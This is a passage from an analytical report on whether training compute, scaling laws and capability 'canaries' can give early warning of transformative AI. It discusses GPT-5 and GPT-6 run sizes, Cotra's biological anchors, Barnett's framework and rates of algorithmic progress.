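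Training runs are probably smaller than the trend implies, and developers are probably also not disclosing some large ones. In 2025 many of the best models came from modest runs. Epoch AI found that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. A shortage of chips was one reason. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs (the type of chip that does most AI work) at the start of 2025. A run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and probably more. Using about half the company's chips for three months would, in You's words, "be pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI also needed them for customers and experiments.

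Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP shows the lack of disclosure. Epoch AI rated its compute estimates "high-precision" for only nine of the 33 models on the list. Those nine are from developers such as Meta, Nvidia, xAI and Huawei, and none are from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Another eight models have no compute figure, and all eight are from OpenAI or Google.

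This weakens a sign that looked useful earlier. In the first section's example, an end to record-breaking runs halved the odds that TAI was near, but that assumed outsiders would know about a new record. Today a developer could set one and outsiders might not be able to tell, which is roughly what happened with GPT-6.

### Why GPT-5 was a smaller run than GPT-4.5

OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed around 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Instead, OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues. No earlier GPT model had used less training compute than its predecessor.

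GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was a very large pretraining run and probably an attempt to build GPT-5. Many people found it disappointing. You believes OpenAI judged it worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models and regarded this as "a big disaster".

Its size is uncertain, and Epoch AI's figures differ. The list from mid-2025 gives 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, inferred with low precision. The article on GPT-5 uses an illustrative pretraining cost of $200 million, which would buy about 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at $2 per chip-hour and 30% utilization. A footnote to the same article suggests that the true cost was a little below Grok 4's $500 million, which would buy more than twice as much compute.

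OpenAI could build a better model with less compute because it had found a cheaper way to improve models. Developers follow pretraining with post-training, which shapes the model's behavior and, increasingly, uses RL to teach it to reason through problems. Until 2024, they typically spent a hundred times more compute on pretraining than on post-training. Around September 2024, new methods made it worthwhile to spend much more on post-training. Tripling post-training compute now helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, at a small fraction of the cost. In Epoch AI's illustration, GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. The new methods could match its performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

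Epoch AI argues that OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself because it had too little time and too little compute for the experiments. Post-training at scale takes a lot of trial and error, which is slower and more expensive on a bigger model. It also needs good data, which takes time to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and some customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since November 2023. OpenAI may also have chosen a small model to save on running costs, though it could have made the same savings by training a small model to imitate a large one.

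GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, even though its training run was smaller. Anyone watching run sizes as a warning sign would have missed this improvement. OpenAI's total spending on R&D compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI estimates based on projections reported in the press.

Epoch AI predicted that this would not last. By one estimate, developers could increase the compute used for the new kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at a hundredth of pretraining compute would match pretraining in eight months. After that, increasing post-training would take about as much compute as enlarging the whole run. OpenAI was also about to receive far more chips. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, though it said a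 shortage of good data or suitable RL tasks might prevent this.

### What outsiders know about GPT-6

The prediction seems to have been right. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and said the model came from its largest training run ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its site in Abilene, Texas. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, repeated the number of chips in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* but would not discuss the model's architecture or internal details. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, identified the chips as Grace Blackwells in a post that Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reproduces. Each is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

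That leaves utilization and duration. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts the run at 90 to 120 days, without giving a source. The AI commentator Alan D. Thompson has a longer estimate. In Thompson's *GPT-6* (2026), a running timeline of the model, training starts around January 2026 and pretraining ends around July. With 100,000 chips and Denain and Wu's range for pretraining utilization, the formula gives:

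| Length of run | At 15% utilization | At 35% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 2.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 6.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
| 120 days | 3.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 9.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
| 180 days | 5.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 1.4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |

Four of the six results are above Grok 4's 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The true total could be higher, because OpenAI used "more than" 100,000 chips and may have done some of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which these chips do twice as fast. It would be lower if RL made up a large share of the run. GPT-6 Astra has probably broken the record, but the range is too wide for anyone outside OpenAI to be sure. It is also too wide to test You's late-2025 forecast that no developer would do a new pretraining run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP until 2027.

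Even the highest figure in the table is well below the 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> expected from the fivefold trend. So growth really has slowed, and poor disclosure explains only part of the standstill.

The next run may close much of the gap. Huang wrote that 400,000 GPUs were "coming online next". Infobae calculates that these would fill about 5,600 server racks drawing 140 kilowatts each, or 1.2 GW in total with cooling and other overheads. The racks alone would draw about 780 MW, slightly less than the 824 MW of IT power that Epoch AI attributes to Abilene, so the site is about the right size for them. If OpenAI used all 400,000 chips for a 100-day run at 35% utilization, the run would take about 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Huang gave no start date, and OpenAI could divide the chips among several uses.

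### Why the final run is a shrinking part of the picture

Even a precise figure for GPT-6 would cover only a small part of OpenAI's R&D compute. The final runs behind its released models took about a tenth of its R&D compute spending in 2024. Denain and Wu found that final runs also took a small share at two much smaller Chinese developers, about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. Both companies disclosed their R&D compute when they sold shares in January 2026. Nearly half of MiniMax's 23% came from video models, whose compute Denain and Wu could estimate only roughly. These percentages measure spending, and final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

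The share of OpenAI's R&D compute that goes to final training runs seems to have fallen since 2024, though three companies are too few to establish a trend. Infobae estimates that the GPT-6 run cost $500 million to $1 billion, at $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that goes to R&D, as in 2025, then GPT-6, the largest run in the company's history, took 2 to 4% of the year's R&D compute. OpenAI released other models in 2026, so the share for all its final runs is higher, but it would take three to five runs as expensive as GPT-6 to bring it back to a tenth.

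Experimental training runs have become very large. Lee (2025) calculated that the largest data center could do more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's in a month (*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). Lee expects Microsoft's Fairwater site to be able to do more than 225 a month by the end of 2027, using nearly 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. A company could therefore do many experiments as large as GPT-4's final run without releasing any of them as products that outsiders could count.

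One developer's experiments also lower costs for others. A developer at the frontier has to try many ideas to find the few that work. A rival that learns the results, from publications, rumors or the finished model's answers, can skip much of that expense. Denain and Wu therefore expected followers to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai does not, so the evidence is weak. If they are right, though, a follower's small run could produce a model that took the leader years of research, and the run's size would be a poor guide to how close that follower is.

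RL also makes training compute harder to measure. It uses chips at low utilization, so a company may occupy its chips for months and still report a modest number of FLOP. Epoch AI also raises, without settling, the question of whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote its training data. The answer could change the small model's total many times over.

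The training total also excludes the compute a model uses after training. Reasoning models get better answers by working longer on each question, and developers now also have several copies work together. Thompson quotes a report in *TIME* on a demonstration of GPT-6 Astra, in which 16 agents split a research-level mathematics problem into parts and assembled a proposed proof. A company with a large supply of chips could go from 16 agents to thousands without starting a new training run.

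Final training runs could still grow quickly even if chip purchases slow down, because they now use only a small share of each developer's compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that runs may keep growing fivefold a year while a company's total compute grows more slowly. If the total grew 2.5-fold a year, for example, runs that started at a tenth of the company's compute would double their share each year and need all of it after a little over three years. During that time, someone who followed only the purchases would underestimate how fast the runs were growing.

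### How long runs last, and how much notice they give

The length of a training run matters for warning, as well as its size, because the finished model does not exist until the run ends. Epoch AI studied 38 leading language models and finds that the length of runs has multiplied by about 1.4 each year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5.

They can't keep lengthening for long, because a developer that waits can start with better chips and algorithms. Suppose it wants the strongest possible model by a fixed date. Each extra month of training adds computation, but it also means starting a month earlier, with worse technology. If technology improves at a continuous rate *r*, a run of length *L* is worth an amount proportional to

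**L × e<sup>−rL</sup>**

which is greatest when *L* = 1/*r*. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much compute per dollar. Then *r* = ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4 a year, and the best length is 1/1.4 of a year, about 8.6 months. The 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the historical trend, runs would reach this limit in May 2027, though any date from August 2025 to September 2029 is plausible.

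The calculation assumes smooth progress and, in effect, that developers can't upgrade halfway through a run. But Epoch AI believes a developer can add newly acquired chips during a run with some engineering effort, so an observer who counted the chips on the first day might underestimate the final total.

Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, growth will slow unless developers use more chips to compensate, either by building data centers faster or by spreading a run over several sites. Both options would make the data centers described in the previous section a more important warning sign.

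The formula also implies that faster progress in algorithms makes shorter runs optimal. If algorithms improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, the optimal length would fall from 8.6 months to about 4.6. The warning time between the start of a run and its result would therefore be shorter when AI was advancing fastest.

GPT-6 roughly illustrates how much notice there is today. Oracle began delivering the first racks of Grace Blackwell chips to Abilene in June 2025, about 15 months before the release. If Thompson's dates are right, training began about eight months before the release. By August 1, 2026, OpenAI was publishing mathematical results from an internal version, so a system with much of the final model's ability existed a month before customers could use it. Measured to that date, the start of training gave about seven months' notice.

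Outsiders had less warning, because OpenAI did not announce when the run began. On March 12 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was training a model at Abilene that might be the best in the world. Thompson thinks this was probably GPT-6, but GPT-5.5 finished training that same month, and Altman may have meant that model. Someone who heard the remark could not have known whether the model would be released in six weeks or in almost six months.

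The time between training and release has also shrunk. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and came out the following March. GPT-5.5 came out only weeks after its training ended. By Thompson's account, OpenAI paused RL on GPT-6 in mid-August, resumed it on August 28 and released the model six days later. A government that waited for a finished model before starting its own tests would have had about seven months to test GPT-4 before release, but less than a week to test GPT-6.

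## What the size of a run says about what the model can do

Suppose an outsider learned exactly how much compute OpenAI used to train GPT-6. To treat that number as a warning of TAI, the outsider would have to infer how well the model predicts text, then what tasks it can do, and then whether a system that does those tasks could transform the world. There is good evidence for the first inference, mixed evidence for the second, and very little for the third.

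### From compute to prediction error

In pretraining, the loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token. It can't fall to zero, because what people write is partly unpredictable. A scaling law is a formula that relates the loss to the size of the model and the amount of data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form, which with simpler letters is

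**L = E + A/N<sup>a</sup> + B/D<sup>b</sup>**

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model could remove, and researchers estimate the remaining constants from many training runs. Compute is about 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade a larger model against more data. If it makes the best trade, the removable error shrinks as a power of compute C:

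**L − E is proportional to C<sup>−ab/(a+b)</sup>**

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that, with the best-known estimates of the constants, halving the removable error takes about 90 times as much compute. Training runs that grow fivefold a year would take nearly three years to grow that much.

The general pattern has held over many orders of magnitude, but researchers have found the constants harder to estimate. The first influential study, in 2020, concluded that developers should increase parameters much faster than data, and several developers then built models too large for their data. A 2022 study found that the two should grow at the same rate. Later work traced the disagreement to choices of method, such as which parameters to count.

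Scaling laws fitted to small models have a particularly bad reputation. Lourie and colleagues think the main cause is poor tuning of the settings researchers choose before each run, such as how strongly the model adjusts to each mistake. Small models are very sensitive to these settings. When the team tried four combinations of settings per model size, on models of 4 to 34 million parameters, they could not see any law. With 256 combinations they got an accurate law, which they tested on a model of 268 million parameters. They warn that even then, small errors compound with further extrapolation.

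A developer that tunes its runs carefully can forecast the loss of its next model fairly well. An outsider doesn't know the settings or the data, and can't compare losses that two developers measured on different text.

### From prediction error to test scores

People buy models to do tasks, so it matters how well compute or loss predicts the ability to do them. In an early study of this, David Owen of Epoch AI fitted S-shaped curves relating compute to scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench, two large collections of test questions. Matthew Barnett's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (Epoch AI, 2023) reports that scaling laws could account for past scores on most of the tasks Owen considered, and that average scores across many tasks rose smoothly.

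Later studies found that scores on individual tasks were less predictable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, as the loss fell, scores got worse, rose before falling, jumped suddenly, fluctuated or showed no trend. Details of the experiment could also change the pattern. On a test of common-sense questions, the scores of one research group's models improved smoothly while those of another's went up and down, although the two groups had used some of the same training data.

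Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found more regularity by estimating the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given level of pretraining compute, rather than the score of a typical model. They used about 5,000 existing evaluations and ran more than 2,000 new ones. On four of six benchmarks, a curve fitted to one period's models also described the next period's, with the share of models below the curve within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On hard mathematics problems, newer models kept beating the old curve at the same compute. Most of the models have weights that anyone can download, so the result may not hold for the leading closed models. Accounting for compute also improved the estimates less than one might expect. The average error in those shares was 2.2 points with the curve and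 3.6 points with a flat line that ignored compute.

The two results are compatible because more compute raises the best score that developers can reach on a broad test, while one model's score on a given task depends on much besides compute. The best score matters more for a warning, but hard mathematics is probably closer to what TAI would need than the tests with stable curves are.

Forecasts also get worse as the gap in compute grows. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) predicted a model's results on one benchmark from models trained with less compute. The forecasts were useful only when those models had at least about a hundredth of the larger model's compute. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports good extrapolations over only two to four times the compute. More flexible methods help somewhat. In *Neural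 Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), a neural network trained to forecast accuracy on 66 tasks was off by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-curve. The compute used in training runs has historically grown about a hundredfold in three years, so it may be a fair guide to the next generation of models but not to the one after that.

A test score also depends on how much compute the model may use while answering. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that leading models improved with more of this compute on all seven benchmarks studied. Typical published tests understated the models' performance considerably in research mathematics and hacking, but much less in health questions and software engineering. Even when the size of a training run is known, published scores can therefore understate what the model can do, and the gap is large in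 two areas where a warning would be especially useful.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

If important abilities appear suddenly once a run is large enough, smaller runs will give no warning of them. In 2022, "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" reported that on some tasks, models below a certain size scored no better than chance while larger ones did well. A year later, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" argued that these sudden jumps were mostly produced by the choice of score.

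Fogelson and colleagues extend the second group's argument with a simple model. Suppose that a question has an answer 100 tokens long, that the model must get every token right, and that its chance of getting each one right is e<sup>−L</sup>, where L is now the removable error. Then its chance of getting the whole answer right is e<sup>−100L</sup>. With an invented starting error of 0.05, and 90 times more compute for each halving, the results are:

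| Compute, relative to the first model | Removable error per token | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.7% |
| 90 | 0.025 | 8% |
| 8,100 | 0.0125 | 29% |
| 730,000 | 0.00625 | 54% |

The error halves at every step, but the first model would most likely score zero on a test of 50 such questions. Someone who saw only that score would think the ability was absent, but could have anticipated it by giving partial credit. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) used about 100 public models to show that several supposedly emergent abilities follow smooth S-curves that are predictable from small models.

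But some jumps remain even with partial credit, and Lourie, Hu and Cho cite work in which some remained under every score the researchers tried. Real progress can also be much faster than in the table. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the best models did little better than guessing on a set of very hard science questions in early 2023, and outscored PhD-level experts by early 2025. Two years of growth in compute, even counting better algorithms, would cover little more than one row of the table. The simple model leaves out post-training and longer reasoning, which probably account for much of the difference.

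Barnett has another reason to expect few sudden jumps in economic value. Jumps are common on narrow tasks that depend on knowing a trick, such as continuing a number sequence produced by a hidden rule. But economic value usually comes from doing many things reasonably well, so jumps in single skills should average out. This is persuasive for growth in output, but less so for abilities that are dangerous on their own, or for work that is useless until the last step succeeds. An AI that could do nine tenths of a research project might add little until it could do the remaining tenth, and then add a great deal.

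### Where to set the alarm

Even if we could forecast test scores perfectly, we would not know which scores, or how much compute, would mean TAI. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), written for Open Philanthropy, is the best-known attempt to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. Cotra used the human brain as evidence that some amount is enough.

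Nobody knows which biological process is the right comparison, so Cotra used six and gave each a probability. The medians below come from Epoch AI's visual summary and the probabilities from Cotra's own text. The three "horizon" rows assume a network that does about ten times as many operations per second as a brain. They differ in how much experience the model needs before it's possible to measure whether a change in its behavior was an improvement.

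| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median FLOP | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback within about 17 minutes | 10<sup>32</sup> | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
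| Long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10<sup>37</sup> | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution used | – | 10% |

For the low extreme, a human brain that does 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second for a billion seconds does 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in total. Cotra raised this about a thousandfold, partly because AI models need far more experience than people do. GPT-3 was trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text. For the high extreme, evolution, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a tiny worm. About 10<sup>21</sup> such animals, each doing 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP per second for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, do 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP in total.

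Cotra then assigned zero probability to amounts below about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, because the largest run of 2019 had used that much without producing TAI. Cotra also lowered the probability of amounts up to 10<sup>27</sup>, since companies could already have afforded many of them and would probably have spent the money if it were profitable. These changes removed about 30% of the probability in the lifetime anchor and 10% in the short-horizon one. The remaining probability still covered more than 13 orders of magnitude.

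Barnett's framework starts from the scaling law instead of the brain. Its central assumption is that if nobody can tell a model's work from that of human experts, the model is at least as competent as they are. The removable error measures how fast a perfect judge could tell the two apart. If it is 0.1 per token, a judge who wants odds of 100 to 1 needs about 46 tokens on average, which is the natural logarithm of 100 (about 4.6) divided by 0.1. If the error is 0.001, the judge needs about 4,600 tokens, the length of a short scientific paper. Human judges are less perceptive and need more text, which lowers the compute required to fool them.

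If each halving of error takes 90 times the compute, a hundredfold cut takes roughly 10<sup>13</sup> times the compute. Barnett estimated that fewer than about 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP, with 2022 algorithms, would probably be enough to match people over texts longer than an average scientific manuscript. This is a soft upper limit on the compute needed for TAI, since there may be ways to build it that take less compute than imitating human writing so closely. Barnett's own estimate centered on 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. If the distribution is roughly a bell curve, about two thirds of the probability lies between 10<sup>29</sup> and 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP.

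This range is narrower than Cotra's because Barnett's method doesn't require choosing between a lifetime and the whole of evolution. But the method relies heavily on the assumption that a law measured on ordinary internet text also holds for the hardest intellectual work. Barnett acknowledges this and says one might add two orders of magnitude to correct for it.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the requirement is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next ten orders of magnitude of effective compute. Physical compute in the largest run grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so effective compute grows 15-fold, or 1.18 orders of magnitude, a year. The chance of reaching the requirement in the next year is then 1.18 ÷ 10, or about 12%.

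If the year passes without TAI, 8.8 orders of magnitude remain, and the chance for the following year is 1.18 ÷ 8.8, or 13%. The table continues the calculation. Its last column assumes, as Cotra does, a 10% chance that the requirement lies beyond the range.

| Years passed without TAI | Orders of magnitude passed | Chance in the next year | Same, if 10% lies beyond the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12% | 11% |
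| 2 | 2.4 | 15% | 13% |
| 4 | 4.7 | 22% | 18% |
| 6 | 7.1 | 40% | 29% |
| 7 | 8.2 | 67% | 41% |

In this example, several years of huge runs without TAI should make people more worried, though they may relax instead. The last column rises more slowly because each year without TAI also makes it more likely that the whole range was wrong.

One announced run changes these numbers very little. A run of the expected size changes nothing, because the 12% already includes it. A run twice that size covers an extra 0.3 orders of magnitude and raises the chance for that year from 12% to 15%. To add ten percentage points, a run would have to be about ten times larger than expected. Outsiders' estimates of GPT-6's size differ by a factor of almost five, so learning the true figure would change the chance by at most seven points.

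The width of the range matters far more. If it were five orders of magnitude instead of ten, the chance for the first year would be 24%, so evidence that narrowed the range would be more useful than better estimates of any run's size.

### How better algorithms lower the threshold

If algorithms become *g* times as efficient each year, the physical compute that TAI requires falls too:

**Requirement after t years = requirement today ÷ g<sup>t</sup>**

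Suppose training transformative AI (TAI) would take 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP today, far more than any known run. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the requirement drops to 10<sup>27</sup> in a little over four years, which is within the range of estimates for GPT-6. By then a run of that size would be unremarkable, and several developers could afford one. GPT-5 is a milder example, since it outperformed GPT-4.5 at many tasks after a smaller run. Even if runs stopped growing, algorithmic progress would lower the requirement by about half an order of magnitude a year, which in the worked example gives a 5% chance of TAI in the first year.

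Estimates of the rate vary a great deal:

- MacAskill and Moorhouse use threefold a year for training. They cite an informal estimate by Anthropic that better post-training and use of models adds another factor of three.
- *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds only about 2.1-fold a year between 2017 and 2023, where an earlier study had found 2.8-fold.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives four- to eightfold, depending on the method and the models used for comparison. One of its 95% intervals runs from no progress at all to tenfold.

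In the worked example, the chance of TAI in the first year would be 10% if algorithms improved 2.1-fold and 16% if they improved eightfold. The disagreement about algorithmic progress therefore affects this estimate about as much as not knowing the size of GPT-6.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the source of the low estimate, attributes 88% of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) to changes that help more at larger scale. The main ones are the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between parameters and data. If that is right, small developers gain much less from new algorithms than large ones do, and the compute requirement falls mostly for those already doing big runs. That partly restores the value of watching large runs. It would also mean that progress in algorithms came largely from growth in compute and might slow if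 that growth did.

Cotra's headline forecast went wrong because it underestimated this rate. Cotra expected the compute needed for a given result to halve every two to three years, mainly on the evidence of one study of image recognition, and called this the least researched part of the model. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the expected 3.6-fold. Over five years, that is growth of about 140,000-fold instead of 600-fold. Cotra's median date was around 2050. John Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's extension of the model and got 2030.

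A figure near the middle of the estimates for GPT-6's training run is 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year for six years, that is equivalent to about 4 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP with 2020 algorithms. This is above the median of Cotra's lifetime anchor and 2.4 orders of magnitude below the median of the short-horizon anchor. At 15-fold growth a year, runs would reach the short-horizon median in about two years and the medium-horizon median in about four. Barnett's estimate uses 2023 algorithms, with which the same run is equivalent to 1.6 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. If that estimate is a bell curve, the chance of crossing the threshold in the next year is about 10%, close to the figure in the worked example. These figures are rough, because progress at predicting text may not carry over fully to whatever TAI requires.

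### How far to trust compute as a guide

The best argument for watching compute is that it has grown regularly enough to forecast. Years before the current data centers existed, Cotra forecast both spending and the price of computing fairly accurately, and correcting one badly chosen number brings the forecast close to what many people now expect. Compute is also hard to fake. A developer can train a model to do well on a particular test, but it can't do a run on 100,000 chips without buying or renting them and powering them. An observer who follows compute also doesn't need to guess which abilities will matter.

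There is some direct evidence that compute improves the ability that matters most for TAI, doing long tasks unaided. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share their algorithms and differ mainly in compute. Time horizon rose fairly regularly with training compute over about four orders of magnitude of compute. Both families predate most of the recent work on reasoning.

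Outsiders can hardly test how training compute relates to capability in today's leading models. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined public records for 62 systems up to August 2026. Training compute was missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every one from 2026. All 35 open-weight systems had a compute estimate, but none had a METR time horizon. Only seven systems had both measurements, too few to separate the effect of compute from that of algorithms, data or the way METR ran the test.

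The measure of ability also changes. When METR revised its tests, the horizons of the seven systems tested on both versions did not all shift by the same factor. Costa estimates that a doubling on the old scale corresponds to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one, so joining the two series would make progress appear to speed up when only the test had changed.

Compute is therefore useful for estimating how fast the risk accumulates over several years, but a poor trigger for an alarm. It might become a somewhat better trigger if developers disclosed more. METR has measured 26 of the closed systems in Costa's sample, so publishing the missing compute figures would raise the number with both a compute figure and a METR measurement from seven to 26.

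## Near-transformative systems as warnings: which abilities to watch for

Abilities are more directly related to TAI than training compute is, so they should make better warnings, but choosing which ones to watch is hard. Since nobody can measure Davidson's 20% mark, an observer needs to watch for testable abilities that are likely to appear well before TAI.

### Choosing canaries

In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) propose a method for finding abilities that would give early warning of transformative progress. They call these abilities canaries, after the birds coal miners once carried underground because the birds collapsed before the gas could kill a person.

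Researchers choose an event they want to foresee and ask experts what stands in its way. The experts should answer only about what they know. A machine-learning researcher can say where today's methods fail, and a psychologist can say which human abilities machines lack, but neither has special knowledge of when human-level AI will arrive. The researchers then restate each limitation as a milestone, so "models forget what they did last week" becomes "models remember what they did last week".

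Next, the experts draw a map of the milestones, in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A would allow progress on B. Finally, they pick as canaries the milestones that have many outgoing arrows or lie on the only route to something important.

Cremer and Whittlestone tried this on "high-level machine intelligence", which they define as AI that matches an average adult on the main cognitive abilities that economically relevant tasks require. They used interviews that Cremer had conducted with 25 experts from fields including computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience. *Artificial Canaries* names three candidates:

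- Variable binding, which means representing things in separate, abstract parts that a model can recombine. The authors expected it to underlie grammar, mathematical reasoning, the formation of concepts and flexible memory.
- Flexible memory, the ability to store, recognize and reuse knowledge. They expected it to unlock continual learning and the revision of old conclusions when new information arrives.
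- Positing unobservables, the ability to use concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or a person's intentions.

The experts supplied only the limitations, and Cremer and Whittlestone drew the map themselves. They did so without the group discussion that they consider the method's main value, and they call the result far from definitive. A more basic problem for anyone who wants a warning is that the map doesn't show how much time separates one ability from the next. It may show that flexible memory comes before continual learning, but not whether the gap is five years or five weeks. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that progress after a canary could be very rapid. They also recommend a low bar for calling something a canary, since watching one that turns out not to matter does less harm than missing one that does.

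### How earlier lists have fared

Oren Etzioni, who then headed the Allen Institute for AI, published a list of four canaries in early 2020. *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the article and argues with it point by point. Enough time has passed to check both lists:

| Canary | Has it happened? | When | Did people treat it as a warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etzioni: real conversation on a rich topic | Yes | November 2022, with ChatGPT | Some did, in an open letter of March 2023 that asked for a pause |
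| Etzioni: self-driving cars at human level | Mostly, where they operate | Gradually since 2020 | Mainly of road accidents |
| Etzioni: AI doctors | Only in narrow trials | New prescriptions from October 2026 | Mainly of medical risks |
| Etzioni: AI that formulates its own learning problems | Partly | 2026 | Yes, some developers and METR track it |
| Cremer and Whittlestone: positing unobservables | Probably | No clear date | No known case |
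| Cremer and Whittlestone: variable binding | Nobody can say | – | No known case |
| Cremer and Whittlestone: flexible memory | Partly | No clear date | No known case |

Several of these verdicts are debatable. Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week and have 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's November 2026 article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. But Etzioni worried about unusual situations, such as a person in a wheelchair crossing the street, and those still cause trouble. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars drove into a construction closure.

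The AI doctor that Etzioni proposes as a warning sign would have to approximate a human doctor across a wide range of tasks. In the Utah pilot that Becker's Hospital Review described in October 2026, an AI can prescribe only from a short list of acne treatments, and a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. The law may permit much less than current models can do, so a warning sign that requires deployment could appear long after the ability exists.

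The 2021 list is harder to check because it describes what goes on inside a model instead of what the model can do. Cremer and Whittlestone thought mathematical reasoning depended on variable binding, and AI systems now prove research-level theorems. Either the models acquired variable binding without anyone noticing or they prove theorems without it, and in both cases it failed as a warning sign. A useful list would pair each ability with a test and a score.

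Etzioni expected that once a canary collapsed, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide which lines AI should not cross. The LessWrong reply points out that the same canaries were supposed to show that human-level AI was near, and that preparing for it might take many years. It adds that, by Etzioni's reasoning, a government could wait for a local outbreak before funding disease control. Etzioni has been right so far about the one canary that has clearly collapsed, because four years have passed since ChatGPT without TAI. But that canary collapsed less than three years after an article cited Alexa's inability to work out what "it" referred to as evidence that human-level AI was far away.

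### RAND's indicators, and why they are not tripwires

Sarma and colleagues list five areas to monitor, grouped by what decision-makers can observe rather than by theories of intelligence. This avoids the main problem with the 2021 list. The last column below adds what happened later in 2026.

| Area | What to monitor | Status in early 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about new problems | Tests designed to resist memorization | Well below experts on the most novel tasks, such as ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 |
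| AI research and development | Share of tasks automated, contribution to new ideas | People still direct research strategy | People still central at OpenAI |
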